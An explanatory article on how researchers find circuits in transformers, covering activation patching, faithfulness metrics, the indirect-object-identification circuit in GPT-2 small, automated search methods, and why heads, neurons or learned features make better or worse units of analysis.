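# Choosing how to divide a transformer and where to intervene when searching for circuits

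## What a circuit is and how one is found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. They usually start from one narrow behaviour of a trained model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the internal parts that produce it. A circuit is a small set of such parts, often with the connections between them, that accounts for the behaviour. The idea comes from work on image-recognition networks. Since 2021 researchers have applied it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models.

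There is no single correct way to divide a transformer into parts, so anyone looking for a circuit has to choose what counts as a part. They also have to choose where to intervene in the model, what to replace the removed activations with, and how to score the result. Two careful researchers can make different choices and find different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

### The forward pass of a transformer

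A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. These scores are called logits. Exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to logits.

The pass starts with a vector for each token. Every token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention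 heads and one MLP block.

An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key measures how well the two match, and a function called softmax turns these dot products into weights that sum to one. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, while the values and the fourth matrix determine what the head adds to the stream.

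A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a fixed nonlinear function. Each result is the activation of one neuron. The block then multiplies the list of activations by a second matrix to return to the stream's width.

Apart from a normalisation step before each block, one layer does this to the stream:

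x_out = x_in + (sum of the head outputs) + (MLP output)

The MLP block's input is x_in plus the head outputs. Ordinary code stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same result as running each head separately and adding the outputs, so the sum over heads is exact.

### From the forward pass to a graph

Because every output stays in the sum, a head in layer 9 receives the combined output of every head and MLP block in earlier layers. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the input vectors, each head, each MLP block and the logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as part of an input. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes and edges, that connects the input to the logits.

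The number of edges in the graph depends on how one defines each head's inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. Counting separate query, key and value inputs for each head produces this total, with 31,320 edges going into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. With a single input per head, the same model has 11,611 edges.

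### Activation patching

The graph shows which parts could influence which others. To find out which ones matter for a behaviour, researchers change an activation during a forward pass and observe the output. The standard technique, activation patching, requires two prompts that differ only in the detail that produces the behaviour. For example, if the clean prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary" next. Hanna and colleagues corrupt this prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

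The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount doesn't change this difference, so the score separates the choice between the two names from the prediction that some name comes next. The procedure takes three forward passes. The logits below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. **Clean run.** On the clean prompt "Mary" gets 16.0 and "John" 12.0. The logit difference is 4.0, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John".
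2. **Corrupted run.** On the corrupted prompt the logits are 14.2 and 13.8, a difference of 0.4. The researcher saves the output of every head.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the clean prompt again but overwrites one head's output with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes. The logits are now 15.0 and 12.8, a difference of 2.2.

Patching this one head lowered the score by 1.8, half of the 3.6 difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A head has no measured effect in this experiment if patching it leaves the score at 4.0, and it was reducing support for the right answer if patching it raises the score.

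The same operation can be reversed by restoring a clean activation to a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first direction noising and treats it as a test of whether the behaviour needs the unit. The reverse, denoising, tests whether the unit is enough to restore the behaviour.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Researchers apply the same operation to whole sets of units. For a candidate circuit S, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define two quantities, each averaged over many prompts:

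necessity = 1 − (score with S replaced) / (score of the full model)

sufficiency = (score with everything except S replaced) / (score of the full model)

Suppose that replacing the circuit cuts the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, while replacing everything outside the circuit cuts it to 3.1. Necessity is then 0.75 and sufficiency about 0.78. High necessity is weak evidence by itself, since removing any large set of units damages a model. Li and Subramani (2026) also remove a random set of the same size and mix of types in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and count only the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is removed instead.

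Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. It comes from the same experiment as sufficiency, but on a scale that starts at the corrupted run. Hanna and colleagues write it as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. With the numbers above this gives (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 that the plain ratio gave for the same run. The value can pass 1 if the circuit leaves out units that hold the right answer back. Usage varies, too: Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient.

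### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The prompt about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit study of a language model. It set out to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts were generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name scored above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Comparing only the two names is a generous measure of success because it ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The right name's mean probability was only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which checks for the expected next token, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent.

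One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out such a rule, starting at the logits and working back. They first used path patching to find which heads affect the logits directly. Path patching is a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) stood out as raising the logit difference. Heads of this kind attend mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers multiplied name vectors by the heads' value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average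 head.

The next step was to find what makes these "name movers" attend to "Mary". Patching the routes into their queries revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8, and patching the routes into those heads' values revealed earlier heads. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
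| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from the last token to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
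| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' work once those are gone |

One patching result supports the middle of this chain. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on a prompt with the first two names swapped. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now scored above "Mary". Those four heads evidently pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and the later heads depend on that information.

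To the researchers' surprise, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads made up the loss. They kept the eight backup heads that had an effect above 2 per cent and belonged to no other class. They describe that cut-off as arbitrary, so the total of 26 heads depends partly on their choice of threshold.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name prompts. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. They left every MLP block intact. Removing any single block except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task at all with all the later blocks removed. The 87 per cent therefore describes the 26 heads combined with all of the model's MLP blocks. The circuit's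 apparent size depends on the unit counted. Its heads are 18 per cent of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues report 1.1 per cent because they count each head at each token position separately.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues also tried a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their 26-head circuit. They therefore also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The naive circuit easily failed this test. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, most of the original logit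 difference.

### Automated search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-tracing with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC works back from the logits, patching one edge at a time. It permanently deletes an edge if patching it increases the divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, avoids a separate run per edge by estimating all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the score, averaged over a few steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

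On the IOI task, one ACDC run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 listed in the manual study. With a lower threshold, it also found negative name movers and several heads that the manual study does not list. Gradient estimates take less compute than patching but produced less faithful circuits on this task. When Hanna and colleagues used the logit difference, their EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

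### The analyst's choices

Automation takes over the search, but the analyst still specifies what the algorithm searches and what it counts as success. The choices come in this order:

1. **Units:** the parts into which the analyst divides the model.
2. **Site:** the exact place in the forward pass where the analyst makes the change.
3. **Replacement activation:** the value that goes in at that place.
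4. **Score:** the number that decides whether a change matters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues go so far as to define a circuit relative to the method, because the result varies with the graph, the way of selecting edges and the measure of faithfulness. The IOI studies already differ on several of these points:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
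| Units | Attention heads at each token position | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Site, when testing the circuit | A head's whole output | Single edges | Single edges |
| Replacement activation | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Value on one prompt with three unrelated names | Value on the same prompt with the repeated name changed once |
| Score | Logit difference | Distance between output distributions | Logit difference |

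## Why a transformer has no single correct breakdown

The IOI studies use attention heads as units because engineers define the architecture in terms of heads. That makes heads easy to find in the code, but it doesn't show that the model's calculation is divided the same way. One way to check is to change the weights without changing the network's output on any input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls such a change a symmetry. If a symmetry mixes two parts together, no test of the model's inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

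A decomposition is canonical if the model's structure determines it without any choices by the analyst. A transformer's symmetries rule out a canonical decomposition for some kinds of parts but not others.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream at one token position is a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, and it is tempting to ask what each number stands for. Elhage and colleagues argue that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture sets its coordinate axes apart from any other set of perpendicular axes. Layers read from and write to the stream by matrix multiplication. Take any rotation matrix R, whose transpose R' undoes the rotation, and make these replacements throughout the model:

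- the stream x becomes Rx
- every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WR'
- every matrix O that writes to the stream becomes RO

A layer now reads WR'Rx, which equals Wx, the same value as before. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (3, 1), and a neuron reads the first of them. After a quarter turn, the stream is (−1, 3) and the neuron's reading weights have gone from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The neuron still receives 3, but from the second coordinate. The rotation has to change every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, so, as *ARO* (2026) stresses, it couples all the layers.

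Normalisation limits this freedom. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Rotation doesn't affect a vector's size, but the gains belong to particular coordinates. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that, with distinct gains left in place, the only rotations and reflections that still work are those that reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which leaves only reordering them and flipping all their signs together. In numerical checks on seven models, permitted transformations changed the logits by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed them by 105.8.

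These limits apply only to the weights as stored. Multiplying the gains into the next matrix restores the full freedom to rotate without changing the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this to LayerNorm, where neighbouring matrices can also absorb the subtraction of the average, because it is linear.

Individual coordinates can nevertheless stand out in trained models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, such values would have been spread over many coordinates. The researchers then trained a version with a form of RMSNorm that is unaffected by rotation. This model also developed extreme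 values, yet rotating it at random after training barely changed its loss. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. Inspecting single coordinates may therefore reveal something real about how training went, even though the model's function does not depend on those axes.

A claim about "coordinate 447" in a circuit holds only for one choice of axes. A claim about a whole head's output is safer, because rotating the residual stream rotates that output too, and patching in the rotated replacement has the same effect on the logits as before.

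### Inside an attention head

The coordinates inside a head are no more fixed than those of the stream. Written out in full, the match between the query at position i and the key at position j is

score = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_i' (W_Q' W_K) x_j

A head's query and key matrices affect its attention scores only through the product W_Q'W_K, and its value and output matrices affect what it writes only through the product W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat queries, keys and values as intermediate results and study the two products instead. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states exactly how far the queries and keys can change without affecting any score: the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix A, as long as the keys are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A.

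This matters to anyone looking for parts within a head. For example, if the query is (2, 1) and the key is (3, 4), the score is 6 + 4 = 10, and the first coordinate seems to supply 60 per cent of it. If A adds the query's second coordinate to its first, the query and key both become (3, 1). The score is still 9 + 1 = 10, but the first coordinate now supplies 90 per cent of it.

Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), this limits how one can mix query and key coordinates without changing the model's outputs, but places no new limits on the value and output matrices. One can also still scale up a head's queries and scale down its keys to match. This shrinks the gradients on the query weights and enlarges those on the key weights, so a ranking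 of heads by the size of those gradients can change even though the model's outputs do not.

These rewritings preserve the boundary around each head, because each head has its own softmax and its attention pattern, the weights it gives to earlier positions, stays the same. The boundary weakens when heads overlap. If two heads attended to the same positions with the same weights, only the sum of their W_O W_V products would affect the output, so part of one head's product could be moved to the other without changing the result. Elhage and colleagues note a milder version of this problem, in which a head may contribute nothing to a task only because another head already does it.

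There is also more than one exact way to add up the heads' contributions. In a transformer without MLP blocks, the remaining computation is linear once the attention patterns are held fixed and normalisation is set aside. Elhage and colleagues expand this computation into a sum over complete paths from the input tokens to the logits. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 heads but 169 paths: the direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. Each first-layer head lies on 13 of these paths. An analyst could use either the heads or the paths as units, and either set reproduces the logits.

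### Why the nonlinearity favours neurons

Zhao and colleagues show that two linear layers in a row allow any invertible change of coordinates between them. An MLP block's neurons would therefore be as arbitrary as the coordinates of a value vector if the block had no nonlinear function between its two matrices. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately removes most of that freedom.

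ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because it has no negative entries, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation has changed the function, and no adjustment of the second matrix can repair it for all inputs.

We can still reorder MLP neurons without changing the model's output. With ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes affect a neuron's label and scale but never blend two neurons, so MLP neurons are better candidates for parts of the model than stream coordinates are. This reasoning depends only on where the model applies its nonlinear function, so it doesn't establish whether a neuron has one describable job.

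### Dividing the weights

Instead of dividing activations, one can divide the weights. Strung together, all the weights of a model form one long vector, and any vector is the sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. The 2×2 identity matrix I, which returns its input unchanged, is enough to show the difficulty. Let e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1) point along the axes, and let u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2 point along the diagonals. The matrix uu' keeps only the part of an input that lies along u, and likewise for the others. Then

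I = e1e1' + e2e2' = uu' + vv'

Call these the axis division and the diagonal division. Both are exact, and each part gives the following output:

| Input | e1e1' | e2e2' | uu' | vv' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) |

On the input (1, 1), both parts of the axis division contribute to the output, but only uu' contributes in the diagonal division. On (1, 0), only e1e1' contributes in the axis division, but both parts of the diagonal division do. Ablation doesn't settle which part produces the output. With input (1, 1), removing e1e1' leaves (0, 1), removing uu' leaves (0, 0), and removing vv' changes nothing. Each result is correct for the part removed. Any other pair of perpendicular directions also gives an exact division.

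To choose between them, the analyst has to add a criterion. A common one is sparsity over the data, which favors the division that needs the fewest parts on a typical input. Suppose a share p of the inputs lie along an axis and the rest along a diagonal. The axis division then uses 2 − p parts on average and the diagonal division uses 1 + p, so the criterion favors the axis division when p is above one half and the diagonal division when p is below it. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the data. Methods that split a real model's weights into parameter components rely on a criterion of this kind. A transformer's nonlinear steps complicate these methods, because the outputs of separate weight components need not add up to the output of the whole.

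At p = ½ the two divisions tie at 1.5 parts. One could still describe the inputs themselves more sparsely with all four directions, since every input is a multiple of just one of them. That description has more directions than the space has dimensions, and the directions overlap. Reading the input (1, 0) along u gives 0.71, although the input does not lie on that diagonal.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

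Researchers doubted that a model's own parts were the right units to study well before most of them worried about symmetries. Early interpretability work studied neurons one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, describes how single neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A researcher who saw it active could not tell which of its roles mattered on that prompt. Attention heads are often polysemantic too, and some information appears to be spread over several layers. However, some later experiments have produced results more favourable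 to using neurons as units.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input. Superposition works if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Suppose a single number h = f1 − f2 stores two features that are never negative. If only f1 is active, with value 3, then h = 3. If only f2 is active, with value 2, then h = −2. In both cases, ReLU(h) recovers f1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f2. The scheme fails only when both features are active. For example, values of 3 and 2 give h = 1, which is decoded as f1 = 1 and f2 = 0.

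*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this one-dimensional case, a ReLU decoder's error, as a fraction of each feature's variance, shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser. A linear decoder always leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. The paper therefore defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The number of features a layer holds thus depends partly on which decoder the analyst allows.

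A transformer has good reason to share dimensions in the residual stream, because its neurons far outnumber the dimensions they communicate through. GPT-2 small has 48 MLP neurons across its 12 layers for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret for this reason.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If a layer of two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions, neither aligned with a single neuron, both neurons respond to both features. But the layer has as many dimensions as features, and a rotation separates them perfectly. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it computes something useful that the researcher did not think to look for. For example, a network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons will then respond to x + y,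 and a researcher who tests x and y separately will see neurons that seem to respond to two unrelated features.

A rotation is enough to isolate features that merely lie off the neuron axes. Features in superposition outnumber the layer's dimensions, so researchers usually train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find their directions. Sharkey and colleagues caution that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that the superposition hypothesis may turn out to be useful without being fundamentally right.

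### Criteria for choosing a division

Mueller and colleagues call a unit a mediator, a term from causal analysis for a variable through which a cause has its effect. They think a good mediator should meet four criteria, which conflict with one another. It should be sparse, using as little of the computation graph as possible; general, covering a wide range of data; selective, accounting for the behaviour in question and little else; and faithful to the original model.

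Treating the whole model as one unit is fully faithful and general, but it explains nothing about how the model works. Using a full layer as the unit is nearly as uninformative, because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream leaving that layer. If a researcher replaces that stream at every token position with its values from the corrupted run, the rest of the forward pass matches the corrupted run. In the earlier invented example, the logit difference would fall from 4.0 to 0.4 whichever layer the researcher chose.

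Smaller units can separate one influence from another, but they are harder to search. A researcher can test neurons one by one, but just 20 neurons form more than a million possible groups. There are infinitely many directions in activation space, so choosing among them normally requires training, and the result can vary with the data and the random starting point. A trained unit may even represent a concept that the original model lacks. Replacing the model's activations with their learned description can also worsen the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

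A sparse breakdown also need not help people understand the model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could assign one feature to each data point. Only one feature would be active at a time, but we would learn nothing about how the model generalises.

Mueller and colleagues' assessment of the main options comes to this:

| Unit | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best suited to |
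|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | Few to search, covers a lot of data | Hard to interpret, not selective | Finding where to edit |
| Single neuron | Countable and part of the model | Usually polysemantic | Testing a hypothesis, locating a behaviour |
| Learned subspace of several dimensions | Can isolate a variable spread over many neurons | Needs a hypothesis and matched prompts, may be unfaithful | Testing a hypothesis |
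| Learned single direction | Selective and easier to interpret | Depends on training, may be unfaithful | Explaining a behaviour |

The last column shows how the purpose of a study changes the weight of each criterion. Explaining a behaviour requires units that people can understand, although Mueller and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably. Understandable units matter less for testing a hypothesis, because the researcher already has an interpretation in mind. The main test is whether intervening on the unit changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Someone editing a model cares mainly about whether the edit works and what else it disturbs.

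Sharkey and colleagues describe the search for units as carving a network "at its joints", and they regard the lack of an agreed method as a gap in theory. They note that work on causality has not yet produced canonical mediators. They also treat decomposition as provisional, with researchers describing what the parts do, testing those descriptions, and revising the division if the tests fail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network, and would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model.

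Even within one task, the best way to divide a transformer can depend on the purpose, as the IOI circuit shows. A researcher testing whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name needs a unit that carries only that position, and a subspace of the heads' outputs may fit better than the heads themselves. Whole heads with names such as "name mover" may be good enough for explaining the algorithm to other people. Someone who wants to stop the model from repeating names may only need to know which layer to change.

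## Choosing among the model's own parts: heads, MLP blocks and neurons

An analyst who does not want to train a second network can work with the parts that the architecture already defines, usually attention heads, MLP blocks or single MLP neurons. Two analysts who choose the same kind of part start from the same list. These kinds of parts differ greatly in size. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and each block contains 9,216 neurons.

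### What heads and blocks are good for

A head is the natural unit when a behaviour depends on moving information from one place in the text to another. Its attention pattern provides evidence that patching does not. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues could see the name movers attending to "Mary" as well as measure what happened without them. A head also performs the same operation on whatever it attends to, so the same name mover works for "Mary", "Sally" and every other name. We can therefore describe how the model does a task across thousands of prompts using only a handful of heads.

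The drawback is that patching a head replaces everything it writes. A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 independent directions, and if it does two jobs on the same prompt, the experiment measures only their combined effect. The head may also do other jobs on other kinds of text, which a study of one task will not reveal.

Patching an MLP block reveals much less than patching a head. It shows that something relevant happens in that layer at that position, but gives little indication of what. That is enough to narrow a search to a few layers before looking at neurons. An analyst who cares mainly about heads can also leave the MLP blocks running normally and exclude them from the search, as Wang and colleagues did, and say so when reporting the result.

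Automated searches often rank heads and blocks in a single list. Li and Subramani tested whether the circuits found this way describe the task they are named after, and whether circuits of neurons do better.

### Reuse, necessity and specificity

They studied five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard halves of a set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contains the units found in at least half of the prompt circuits.

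Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The task's circuit is {a, b, c}, because only those components appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. It includes three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67 per cent.

They tested the circuits by setting units to zero and measuring accuracy on 200 new prompts. Their measure of necessity, as mentioned earlier, counts only the damage beyond that from removing a similar random set:

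necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / (accuracy of the intact model)

If the intact model's accuracy is 90 per cent, and it falls to 72 per cent after removing the random set and 27 per cent after removing the circuit, necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does about as much damage on average.

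Li and Subramani scored the units with EAP-IG, the gradient estimate that Hanna and colleagues use, and separately with relevance patching (RelP). RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that is fixed for the given input. For example, if a neuron's activation function turns an input of 2 into 1.76, RelP uses the ratio 1.76 / 2 = 0.88 instead of the true slope at that point, which is about 1.09. RelP can then score every unit with one backward pass through the model.

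| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Coarse circuits are stable from prompt to prompt, but their effects hardly differ between tasks. Neuron circuits show the reverse pattern. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

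In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, a common pattern when a head is inactive. The other two attended to relevant words in every task. Earlier researchers had interpreted such overlap as a sign that tasks share an algorithm. For example, Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which 78 per cent of the heads in the IOI circuit were also used for a task about coloured objects. Their own results leave open the less interesting explanation that the model needs these parts for almost anything.

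The ranking probably contributes to the overlap. Ten per cent of Gemma 2 2B's 234 heads and MLP blocks is about 24 units, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG the average addition circuit contained 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads, so it included nearly every MLP block in the model. Circuits for other tasks had to resemble it. The random comparison set also cannot match the circuit's mix of heads and blocks, because too few blocks remain outside the circuit. Removing most of the MLP blocks unsurprisingly harms every task about equally, given that GPT-2 small could not do IOI at all without its later blocks.

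RelP offers a partial check because it selects more heads in the Gemma models, where the specificity gap rose from about 1 point to more than 13. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap stayed near zero even under RelP, so the crowding out of heads cannot be the whole explanation. A search that left the blocks intact and ranked only heads would better show how specific heads are.

The two scoring methods also selected different units. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the list of parts more than the choice of task did. The methods differ in more than their gradients. This version of RelP estimates the effect of restoring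 clean activations to the corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over inputs between the two runs. Even so, the low overlap is a reason not to treat one method's list of heads and blocks as an inventory of what a task uses.

### Why the important neurons change between prompts

Few neurons were reused, but removing those few did serious damage on most tasks. The exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

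An appendix to the same study suggests why. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing the 256 features shared by IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while those that select the name vary with the prompt.

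The same reasoning could apply to neurons. If one set of neurons responds to "Mary" and another to "Sally", no fixed list of neurons will cover both prompts, even if the model follows the same procedure on each. A name mover head appears on the lists for both prompts because it copies either name. Heads are therefore a better starting point for describing one procedure across many inputs. Neurons are better suited to questions about what the model used on a particular prompt, or about what separates one task from another.

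Feature circuits resembled neuron circuits in most other respects. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. Coarse circuits in the same model had at least 91 per cent reuse on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons.

The one large difference was in size. The average task circuit had 226 features or 2,242 neurons, with similar necessity. Part of this tenfold gap may come from the counting rule. For neurons, the rule kept the top 10 per cent of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per prompt. For features, it kept the top 10 per cent of only those that received a score, which is between about 1,070 and 3,110 per prompt. The rule therefore made the neuron circuits for single prompts 8 to 22 times larger before anyone checked which units mattered.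 The features also describe the stream after each layer, so they include the heads' output, which the neurons do not. To find out whether features or neurons capture a task with fewer units, one has to compare circuits of equal size.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model had to choose the verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". The researchers ranked the units on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, kept the top k, set the other units in the same candidate set to their averages, and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. They varied k to see how many units each kind of description needs.

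Much of the earlier evidence against neurons as circuit units came from comparisons that used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, rather than the neurons' own activations, as the "neuron" baseline. Those output coordinates are as arbitrary as the residual stream's. Switching to the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, but with RelP the difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The graph contained only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running throughout. The result therefore covers only the MLP blocks' part of the task, just as the 26-head IOI circuit covers only the heads' part.

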